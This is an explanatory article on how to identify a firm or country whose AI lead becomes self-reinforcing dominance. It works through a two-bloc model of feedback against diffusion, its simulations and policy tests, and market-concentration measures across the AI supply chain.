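# How to identify firms or countries whose AI lead is becoming self-reinforcing dominance

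## What is a supercompetitor, and how does it differ from a market leader?

A supercompetitor is a firm or country whose advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) feeds its own growth until rivals can no longer restore competition by their own efforts. Economists, security analysts and AI researchers disagree about whether one will ever exist. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems and spend heavily to stay ahead of one another. Ordinary competition policy can deal with their leads if they fade, as leads in earlier technologies mostly did. But if a lead can start to grow by itself, governments and rival firms would want to know early, because they may have little time to respond.

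Market share, the usual measure of who leads, is a poor guide to whether a lead is becoming self-reinforcing. Suppose Firm A and Firm B each sell access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its day), and each has 40 percent of its market. A year ago, Firm A's rivals needed twelve months to match whatever it released; now they need four. Most of its customers have stayed because they signed long contracts and switching is a nuisance. Firm B's rivals needed four months a year ago and now need eight. Firm B spends its revenue on compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. It uses some of that compute to run AI systems that help design its next model, which earns more than the last. In three years, Firm A may well be one of several sellers, while Firm B may have no serious rival.

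Firm B's widening lead would prove little if luck had caused it. If a fire had closed the main rival's data centre, the gap would also have grown that year, but it would have shrunk once the rival rebuilt. Firm B is worrying because its lead causes its lead to grow further. One year's market share cannot reveal this loop, and a widening gap only suggests it. A leader is on a supercompetitor trajectory while the loop is running but rivals could still respond, and this earlier stage is the one worth detecting.

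### A business word with a stricter meaning

Writers on AI have no settled definition of "supercompetitor", so the one above is a working definition. An older use appears in *The New Supercompetitors* (Thomas Hubbard, Paul Leinwand and Cesare Mainardi, strategy+business, August 2014), which applies the word to a company that changes how its whole industry works by competing on a few things it does unusually well. Its examples include Amazon, IKEA and Toyota.

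Part of their reasoning applies to AI. They drew on the economist John Sutton's work on sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover once it has spent the money. Where firms compete through such spending, as they do when training frontier models, even a very large market may have room for only a few of them. That does not mean only one will remain. In the 2014 account, an industry can hold several supercompetitors at once, which divide the market among themselves and go on competing. The label did not guarantee staying power either. Kellogg Insight's *Getting the Growth Strategy Right* (2014), a business school's account of the same work, gave General Electric as an example of a supercompetitor, and General Electric has since split into three companies.

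The AI sense is stricter because it requires that rivals be unable to restore competition by their own efforts. Rival firms can invest, copy, hire away staff and cut prices. A court that breaks up the leader is not a rival, so a firm could be a supercompetitor even if a government could end its dominance. No such court sits above a country, but rival countries can also use subsidies, export controls and alliances. A leading country therefore has more to overcome before it meets the definition, and less can be done about its dominance once it does.

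### Four kinds of lead

People who write about AI competition often run four ideas together.

| Idea | What the leader leads in | Over whom | Can rivals reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Capability, deployment or infrastructure, for a limited time | Whoever starts later | Yes, and it usually fades without special effort |
| Market power | Control of prices, or of rivals' access, in one market | Customers and competitors in that market | Yes, through new entrants, new technology or a competition authority |
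| Decisive economic advantage | Productivity and income, by a margin that keeps growing | A rival economy | In principle, but hardly by the follower's ordinary means |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Technology and every other source of power together | Everyone | Before it is complete, perhaps; afterwards, probably not |

Market power, the ability to keep prices high or exclude rivals for a sustained time, is the easiest of these to mistake for a supercompetitor's position. The owner of the only ferry to an island may have market power for forty years without getting any better at running ferries. Conversely, Firm B might cut its prices every quarter because more users bring in more revenue and data. A regulator watching for high prices would find nothing wrong while Firm B's lead grew.

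The term "decisive economic advantage" comes from Sytsma's (2026) study of the same name for the American research organisation RAND. It describes a situation in which feedback among AI capability, deployment and investment keeps widening the gap between leader and follower, and nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance in time to matter. Sytsma stresses that this is more than a large first-mover advantage. Even a large lead, such as that of the imagined Firm A, fades if the forces that spread technology are stronger than the feedback, and even a small lead compounds if they are weaker.

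The RAND study describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in its opening pages, but its conclusion says the outcome is not permanent because regimes can shift. Both statements can be true if the follower cannot escape by its usual means but might still escape through a large outside shock or an unusually early and forceful response. The study is also about two economic blocs, and by extension countries. The definition of a supercompetitor applies the idea to firms as well, which goes further than the study because a firm buys its chips and electricity from others and is subject to a government's laws.

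"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has it when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Such an advantage is usually imagined as military, but Forethought explores a peaceful route in which a country that grew faster than everyone else for long enough could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anybody or breaking an international norm. Sytsma is more cautious and leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military dominance.

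Today's leaders are very far from either condition. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Rivals might also try to stop a leader from getting that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, rivals would sabotage it before it succeeded, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Their argument relies on a prediction of how frightened governments would behave, and it assumes that those governments would notice the bid in time.

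### Capacity and intent

All four ideas concern a leader's capabilities rather than its intentions. Public evidence about intentions is plentiful but not very informative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", but a laggard could use the same words. Conversely, a chip supplier that aims only to increase next quarter's sales might reach a position that nobody else can challenge. Sytsma likewise treats decisive economic advantage as a capacity that rests on unequal resources, whatever the leader intends to do with it.

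Intent can, however, affect capacity. Forethought tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Without that effort, its companies would compete to sell abroad, and buyers would learn something from every sale. So a country might need to seek dominance, and give up some income, to become capable of it. A shift towards secrecy or export bans is therefore evidence about how large the country's lead could become, as well as about its motives.

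### The AI stack and the four kinds of candidate

AI products rest on several layers of supply, which analysts call the AI stack. The machines that make chips are at the bottom, followed by the chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud services that rent them out, the models, and finally the applications that people use. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policy debate as too narrow because it tends to look only at semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure. A broader view is important for identifying a supercompetitor, because a firm can look unassailable at one layer but depend on a single supplier at the next.

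Four kinds of candidate work at these layers:

- **AI laboratories**, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build frontier models.
- **Large platforms and cloud firms**, such as Microsoft and Amazon, own data centres and have hundreds of millions of users or business customers.
- **Chip suppliers** include Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print their circuits.
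- **States**, above all the United States and China, pay for some of this, regulate all of it within their borders and can forbid exports.

Google belongs in several places at once, since it builds frontier models, runs a cloud business and designs chips of its own.

A laboratory without its own data centres must rent them, which gives their owner leverage over it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* cites Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's ties to Anthropic as examples. It raises the concern of foreclosure, where a company that controls an essential input, such as cloud computing, may keep it from rival AI developers. These ties make foreclosure possible, but they do not show that anyone has shut out a rival.

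Dependence on suppliers also affects who could become a supercompetitor. Suppose that a laboratory's new model doubles its sales, and that its cloud provider can raise its charges by nearly as much as the added revenue. The laboratory still has the best model and the public attention, but its success now funds the provider's expansion, and any self-reinforcing growth is the provider's. The company that sells chips to the cloud provider can capture the provider's gains in the same way. The best candidate to watch may therefore be a pair of firms bound by contract, or a supplier that most users have never heard of.

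States and firms depend on each other. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that frontier laboratories are indispensable partners for governments because they hold most of the knowledge of what the newest models can do. Firms also have more money to spend on AI. Segal puts American private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024 and federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. That ratio of more than thirty to one somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, since it leaves out defence and compares all private investment with public research funding alone. Governments also have powers besides spending. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Washington could use its control over AI chip production to cut off projects that it considered threatening.

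Even the United States depends on other countries for advanced semiconductors. Forethought judges that no country could make them alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Without machines from the Dutch company ASML, American chipmakers would first have to rediscover ASML's know-how.

### Will leads erode or compound?

Most technological leads have eroded, and many economists expect leads in AI to erode too. A leader's technology spreads to others through trade, imitation, staff moves, publication or theft. This process is called diffusion, and it helps followers catch up because copying a technology takes fewer resources than discovering it. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades of the twentieth century, largely by adopting existing technologies. Forethought sees the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied and improved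 on American training techniques.

In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman also suggests that customers are less tied to a leading AI product than to a leading social network. People had to join the network their friends had joined, but someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a colleague uses Claude, and switching is relatively easy so far. He also doubts that most buyers will need the best model, just as most drivers don't need a car that goes 500 miles an hour. If he is right, a leader could stay ahead for years while its lead became less valuable. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quoted in Fox Business' *America's artificial intelligence advantage faces growing challenge from China's accelerated tech push*, likewise thinks the contest between countries depends on who spreads AI through the whole economy, regardless of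 who has the newest model. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may not work. This exception is large because much of the worry about dominance concerns those fields.

The opposing expectation rests on AI's ability to help design its own successor, which looms and steam engines lacked. The first project to automate its research might set off a feedback loop in which better systems build better systems, and its capabilities could then pull away from everyone else's. 80,000 Hours warns that even if rivals started their own loops some months later, the leader might already have entrenched itself. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lists other features that could set AI apart from earlier automation, including that it takes over cognitive tasks and can scale across the globe. Carvalho presents the radical concentration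 of the world economy as a tail risk, unlikely but grave.

People who expect an AI lead to compound and people who expect it to fade can accept each other's facts. 80,000 Hours grants that the research loop may never start, or may die out and let the laggards catch up. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues this in more detail: a leader can hit a bottleneck and slow down sharply, other teams may share in the next scientific breakthrough, and perfect secrecy would not stop rivals from developing their own strengths. Those who expect leads to fade can grant that AI already speeds up research, because the leader gains nothing on its rivals if everyone's research speeds up equally. The argument for compounding therefore depends on the leader getting more research help from its systems than followers get from theirs, for instance because it keeps its best model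 for internal use.

It also needs that extra help to accumulate faster than rivals can copy the results. A follower who takes six months to imitate each advance can catch up with a leader who makes one advance a year before the next one arrives, but will fall steadily further behind a leader whose advances come faster every month.

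## When does a lead grow instead of fading?

Sytsma's RAND study uses equations to model how feedback and diffusion work against each other in two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The equations assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can do, already exists. Sytsma does not predict when AGI will arrive or who will build it, so the results are not a forecast, but they show what an observer would have to measure and compare.

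### Three gaps and what moves them

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, compares how productive each unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI system supplies it. The deployment gap, z, compares how widely each economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so it is zero when they are level and 0.69 when the leader has twice as much as the follower.

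Three equations give the rate at which each gap changes per year:

- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- Deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, and λx, λz and λh are single symbols.

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent head starts that fade after a limited time. If φ is 0.5, for example, that head start alone puts the leader's technology about 65 percent ahead after a year.

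The three λ terms describe how each gap changes when nothing else acts on it. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, because rivals imitate the technology, adopt AI themselves or build their own data centres. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means the technology gap widens by itself because AI helps to build better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. He allows this only for the technology gap and assumes that deployment and hardware gaps always shrink when left alone.

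The other parameters connect the gaps:

- β is learning from deployment. Running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it. With β at 0.5, a 10 percent lead in deployment adds about 5 percent a year to the technology gap.
- ρ is quality-driven deployment, the extent to which better AI leads to wider use.
- μ is reinvestment, the extent to which a richer leader builds more hardware than the follower.
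- τ is the strength of the hardware bottleneck. It slows deployment whenever the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

The expression min(z, h) in the technology equation means that an economy learns only from the AI it runs. If businesses want twice as many AI systems as the data centres can support, the unmet demand produces no learning.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and machines. Sytsma considers two extremes. If capital adjusts fast, investors immediately supply the machines that the leader's higher productivity justifies, and the income gap equals x + z. If capital adjusts slowly, the same lead produces only 70 percent of that gap at first, and the rest follows as capital builds up. Slow adjustment gives the follower more time but doesn't stop a lead that is already growing, because the technology and deployment gaps widen whether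 or not the machines have arrived.

### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

Even if all three λ terms are negative, so that each gap would close on its own, the leader can pull away if the gaps widen one another strongly enough.

Start with ample hardware, and let the leader have a deployment lead of z. Learning from deployment adds βz a year to the technology gap, and imitation removes |λx|·x, where the bars mean the size of the number without its sign. These two flows balance when x = βz/|λx|. A technology gap of that size adds ρβz/|λx| a year to the deployment gap, which meanwhile loses |λz|·z. The deployment lead grows if the gain exceeds the loss. Cancelling z and multiplying both sides by |λx| leaves the flywheel test:

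βρ > λxλz

The absolute value bars can be dropped because the product of two negative numbers is positive. For a lead to grow, learning from deployment multiplied by quality-driven deployment must exceed the product of the two decay rates. Sytsma derives the same condition from the stability of the full system and calls the loop a development flywheel.

The calculation no longer depends on the size of the lead, so the same test applies whether a leader is 10 percent ahead or ten times ahead.

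When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its data centres support. The hardware gap then takes the place of the deployment gap, and with fast capital the income gap becomes x + h. The technology gap settles at βh/|λx|. Reinvestment adds μ(x + h) a year to the hardware gap, which loses |λh|·h as rivals build. Substituting for x and rearranging gives the hardware test:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

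Neither ρ nor λz appears here, because extra demand for AI has no effect when there are no chips to meet it. Reinvestment helps the leader by strengthening the loop on the left and offsetting part of the hardware gap's decay on the right. Scarcity slows the leader, but it can also lock out the follower if only the leader earns enough to expand, which Sytsma calls a hardware moat. The same comparison applies when capital adjusts slowly, but stability then requires some further conditions.

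### Three cases worked by hand

Sytsma illustrates the tests with several invented economies, which he calls archetypes. The table applies both tests to three of them. Each cell lists the strength of the loop first, then the decay it must exceed.

| Archetype | Ample hardware (βρ against λxλz) | Scarce hardware (βμ against λx(λh + μ)) |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |
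| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.010 against 0.015: shrinks |

In the development flywheel, β and ρ are both 0.9 and all three gaps decay at 0.2 a year. The lead grows because the loop, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, exceeds the decay, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though rivals copy quickly and AI does not improve itself. Deployment expands faster than the data centres do, so the economy would soon run into a hardware limit. Reinvestment of 0.1 is then enough to keep the lead growing, but more slowly. Solving the equations with these values shows the gaps doubling in about a year while hardware is ample and in about four and a half years once it is scarce. Since the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the ratio between the two economies, so a leader twice as rich as the follower becomes four times as rich after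 one doubling and sixteen times as rich after two.

In the scaling wall scenario, AI progress stalls. Learning from deployment is only 0.05 and quality-driven deployment only 0.1, which multiply to a loop strength of 0.005. The two decay rates, 0.25 each, multiply to 0.0625. The lead disappears because this is more than twelve times the loop strength.

The stable gap is the most instructive of the three because its result depends on the supply of chips. With β at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4, the loop is 0.08, well above the decay of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. When hardware is scarce, reinvestment of 0.05 reduces the loop to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, below the decay of 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015. An analyst who studied this leader when chips were plentiful would see a self-reinforcing lead and might expect it to continue. If chips later became scarce and nothing else changed, the same lead would shrink, with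 a half-life of more than thirty years under these equations.

In Sytsma's intelligence explosion archetype, λx is 0.1, so the technology gap grows by itself. The right-hand side of the flywheel test is then negative, and any positive loop passes.

Raising or lowering the main values by 20 percent barely changed the outcomes. But Sytsma chose those values to produce these outcomes, so the archetypes cannot show which outcome is likely.

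### Why most simulated leads grow

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted quickly or slowly.

The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the set-up. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, that requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. Incomes also diverged in the remaining runs, but much less. After 20 years, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower. A self-reinforcing lead can therefore pose little danger for decades.

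A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast capital, the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one. The length of the head start barely changed how many leads faded, as expected from the tests, which don't include the size of the lead.

Self-improving AI was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap (1,942 of 2,024). The hardware loop drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and the development flywheel drove only 2, because growing deployment soon ran into hardware limits. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

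These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws were positive, and every positive draw diverges by construction. If he had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter would have been positive and far more leads would have faded.

Splitting the runs by the sign of λx is more informative. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive value, and nearly four in five of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 that should have had a negative value, somewhat more than half converged and about one in eighteen reached a 100-fold gap. In these simulations, then, extreme dominance is common if AI improvement feeds on itself within the leading bloc, and uncommon though possible if it doesn't. The simulations provide no evidence about which condition holds.

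The upper limit of 0.50 is weakly supported. Sytsma took an outside estimate of how much automated research could speed up AI software, and assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after imitation. Converting the speed-up into λx is also imprecise. If a leader's research always runs three times as fast as the follower's, the technology gap widens by the same amount each year, whereas a positive λx means that the yearly amount increases as the gap grows.

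The ranges for learning from deployment and quality-driven deployment also bias the flywheel test toward a growing lead. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either. The fastest decay rates in the simulations multiply to only 0.108, so the loop outpaces any simulated decay whenever β and ρ both exceed about a third. The hardware test is much closer. At the midpoint of each range, using only negative values for λx, the two sides are 0.026 and 0.028, so modest changes to the ranges would change the result of many runs.

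Diffusion might also be faster than Sytsma allowed. His fastest rate, which halves the technology gap in 2.3 years, is based on how quickly research results lose their value in other industries. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence from AI itself, using scores from LM Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 percent, equivalent to a half-life of about two years. That rate includes any feedback that was helping the leader, so imitation alone may have been faster. But the tenth-ranked model can change, and votes on answers are a rough measure of technology, so the figure is only weak evidence about λx.

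Whether a lead grows depends heavily on how quickly rivals catch up. If they halved the technology gap in six months, λx would be about −1.4. In the development flywheel archetype, the lead would still grow with ample hardware, but with scarce hardware it would fade because the loop of 0.09 would be smaller than the decay of 0.14.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also examined whether a follower could still avoid a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. He compared two policy packages. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. At medium strength, it cuts both reinvestment and learning from deployment by 20 percent, tightens the hardware bottleneck, and makes the technology and hardware gaps decay faster. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical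 standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access. It mainly reduces quality-driven deployment. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each package avoided by year 20.

| Policy and strength | With self-improving AI | Without self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
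| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The tests explain most of this pattern. Strong denial cuts β and μ by 30 percent each, which halves their product, and it speeds up the decay that the hardware test compares with that product. Many leads that depend on reinvestment then start to shrink. But strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a leader with a λx of 0.25 still has 0.19, and its technology gap keeps widening by itself. Where strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it.

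Even without self-improving AI, containment does badly because it mostly targets ρ and λz, which are absent from the hardware test, while the hardware loop accounts for nearly all the extreme gaps in this group. Containment might look much better if the flywheel drove dominance. The percentages for this group also come from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. His results support this best when AI improves itself. In that case, strong denial avoided about a quarter of extreme gaps if the follower acted early, but only 12 percent if it waited for a fivefold gap. The conclusion fits less well without self-improving AI, where strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points and was three times as effective as weak denial at a fivefold gap. A follower that misjudges whether AI is improving itself could therefore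 rush into a weak policy when it had time to prepare a strong one, or spend years preparing a strong policy that no longer works.

All this assumes that a government can change the parameters as planned. The simulations contain no retaliation, no cost to the follower and no allies who refuse to cooperate. The model also cannot show whether a real export ban would reduce β by 20 percent.

### How much the simplifications matter

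The equations are linear, so their coefficients stay the same however large the gap becomes. Real imitation may speed up as a gap widens, because there is more to copy and more to gain from copying it. Sytsma accepts this in an appendix and a footnote, and replies that faster catch-up at larger gaps would make divergence less common and turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. This concession matters because the linear model can't distinguish a leader whose advantage would stop at three times the follower's income from one whose advantage would stop at 300 times.

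The model also assumes, as a simplification, that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If an economy doubles its AI workforce, output isn't held back by other limits, such as a shortage of people to supervise the systems. In an appendix, Sytsma works out a version in which AI and people are imperfect substitutes. While people still do most of the work, a lead in deployment adds less to output, and the loops that pass through deployment are weaker. As AI takes over more of the work, these loops regain their strength. A lead that fades today could therefore start to grow later, even if rivals' policies and the speed of copying stay the same. This makes a single measurement showing a fading lead less reassuring to anyone watching for a supercompetitor.

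Sytsma also leaves out trade between the blocs, alliances, market power and accidents in which people lose control of AI. He argues that the central finding does not depend on any one assumption. This is convincing as a claim about what is possible, since feedback can outpace diffusion in many kinds of economy. His argument does not extend to the shares of runs, which depend heavily on the ranges he chose.

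### What an observer would have to measure

Sytsma advises governments to watch for gaps that stop shrinking and start growing, instead of waiting for AI to pass particular milestones. He proposes monitoring how fast deployment is scaling up, how intensively the leader reinvests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. These correspond roughly to ρ, μ and β. He also recommends preparing responses in advance, since conclusive evidence may come too late to act on.

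The list omits two things the tests require, decay rates and the feedback of AI on its own development. Without the decay rates, nobody can tell whether a strong loop is strong enough. All three indicators could rise quickly, and the lead would still fade if rivals copied even more quickly. The feedback of AI on its own development was present in 96 percent of the extreme gaps in his simulations.

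The next table therefore covers all seven parameters of the tests and the bottleneck, with data that could help to estimate each.

| Parameter | Data that could help to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology feedback | Time that rivals take to match each new frontier model; gains in research speed from AI at leaders and followers | Leaders may keep their best models private |
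| β, learning from deployment | Improvement of models with and without data from users | Developers rarely publish such comparisons |
| ρ, quality-driven deployment | Shifts in use after one developer releases a better model | Price cuts and contracts also move customers |
| λz, deployment decay | Speed at which followers close gaps in AI adoption | Surveys define adoption differently |
| τ, hardware bottleneck | Usage limits, waiting times and rental prices for chips | A shortage may affect both sides equally |
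| μ, reinvestment | Extra spending on chips and data centres for each extra unit of income | Investors and governments also pay for hardware |
| λh, hardware decay | Changes in the gap in installed capacity; construction times | Owners do not disclose all their capacity |

Separating these effects would be difficult even with good data. Leaders tend to have both better models and more users, so a widening technology gap could come from either λx or β. Cases where a firm gains users without having a better model would help. Suppose a phone maker installs one laboratory's model on all its handsets, although the model is no better than rival models. If it then improves faster than they do, learning from deployment is probably strong. If it doesn't, the new users brought revenue but little learning.

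Developers' own statements about this loop are weak evidence. *Echo* (2026), a paper on improving AI agents with data from their users, describes the result as a "self-reinforcing Strategic Moat". The argument is plausible, since users expose a model to specialised tasks that are missing from internet text. But estimating β requires knowing how much those users improved the model and how soon a rival with fewer users caught up.

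### From blocs to firms

The model may also apply to firms, which have the same kind of feedback loops. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models AI companies whose better products attract more users, who then supply data for further improvement. However, the leader's data go stale and its advantage loses value. The paper's basic equations have the same form as the flywheel test, in which the two feedbacks multiplied together must exceed the two decay rates multiplied together for a lead to grow.

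This supports the structure of the test but gives no numbers for it. Zhang and Zhang assume a strength for the data loop that is meant to keep their starting market stable. Their final formula is also flawed. A rise in the ratio of new data to data going stale is supposed to tip the market into monopoly, but they derive the formula at a steady state, where the two are equal by definition, so the ratio is always one and cannot rise to tip the market.

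The two-bloc model fits the AI industry poorly in several ways. A country mostly pays for hardware out of its own income, but a laboratory that has fallen behind can raise billions from investors who hope it will recover, so its current income may be a poor guide to what it can build. The industry also has more than two competitors, so a leader could pull away from the second-placed firm while a third, with a different approach, was catching up with both.

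Businesses that adapt a developer's model also gain some of the learning from deployment. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a market with an established developer, an independent business that adapts its model, and a developer that enters later. The business learns by adapting and running the model. Some of its knowledge may be useful with any model, while some applies only to the first developer's. For instance, a hospital software company might take its tests and its knowledge of clinicians' needs to a new supplier but have to redo the adjustments it made for the old model. The portable knowledge weakens the first developer's advantage, but the knowledge tied to its model makes customers slower to leave. The two-bloc equations don't include these businesses.

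Evidence on use also suggests that quality-driven deployment works differently among firms. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader handled 70 percent of the text processed. Customers apparently want a model near the frontier, but many accept one that isn't the best. Use also spread across more developers between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from automatic model selection, so these findings don't measure ρ for the industry. But they are evidence against the assumption that a small improvement in quality brings a leader most of the customers.

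Analysts can reasonably use the model to work out which loop could be driving a firm's lead and what evidence would count for or against that explanation, but not to calculate whether the firm has crossed a threshold. That calculation would require estimates of β, μ and the decay rates for each company, and equations that include outside investors, independent suppliers and more than one rival.

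## Does a large market share show lasting dominance?

Without those estimates, most arguments about dominance in AI start from market shares, which are easier to find. Economists usually condense a market's shares into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 percent accounts for more than half of the 3,000 points. A single seller would give the maximum of 10,000, and a hundred equal sellers would give 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is 3.3 here.

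In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The merging firms can try to rebut the presumption. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the firms with 20 and 10 percent merged, the index would rise by 400 and the agencies would presume harm.

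These thresholds apply only to mergers. A firm that grows to 90 percent of a market without merging never triggers them, and a self-reinforcing lead would grow this way. The index also measures concentration only on a single date. Firm A and Firm B, the imagined companies with 40 percent of their markets, each add 1,600 points to their market's index, although one lead is fading and the other is growing.

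### What competition authorities ask besides share

Calculating a market share requires defining the market first. Competition authorities often imagine a single company that controls every product in a proposed market, and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount, such as 5 percent. If it would lose too many customers for the increase to be profitable, the proposed market is too narrow, and the authority adds the products those customers would switch to.

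Suppose coding assistants sell for $100 a month and cost $40 per customer to serve. Raising the price to $105 lifts the monthly profit per customer from $60 to $65, so the increase is profitable if fewer than 5/65 of customers (about 7.7 percent) leave. If only 3 percent would leave, coding assistants are a separate market, and market shares should be measured among coding assistants alone.

Many chatbots are free, so an authority applying this test to AI has to ask how customers would respond to worse quality or more advertising instead of a higher price. The test can also mislead when a firm already charges as much as its customers will bear. They would leave if it charged more, which makes the market look competitive even though the firm has already used its power to raise prices.

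How the market is defined can reverse the answer. Akimitsu's study of concentration along the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites research finding that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. AI may have different leaders in consumer chatbots, coding tools for businesses and model access for software developers.

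A firm with a high share of a well-chosen market may still lack lasting dominance. If a new firm could start selling within a year, the leader may not dare to raise its prices. Strong buyers can also limit the leader's power. For example, a laboratory with a large share may depend on a few cloud companies that could build their own models. Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. Each market therefore needs its own investigation of why concentration rose.

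Authorities and courts also consider whether a firm's position will last and whether it shuts out rivals. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of its market, and they look for a position that is likely to last. American law forbids winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out, for example through exclusive contracts, but it allows a monopoly won with a better product. A laboratory that stayed ahead because its AI sped up its own research could therefore become a supercompetitor without breaking the law.

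### Concentration from models to minerals

Akimitsu's study puts most layers of the AI stack on the HHI scale, using figures as of July 2026. Here are the main results.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
| Developers of frontier models, by releases in 2025 | not given | about 490 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
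| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerators (chips for running AI) | 86% (one firm) | not given |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | 92% (Taiwan) | not given |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
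| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Electricity has no index because the shortage comes from the grid, where a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about competition focuses on models, the least concentrated layer, and neglects the suppliers of physical inputs.

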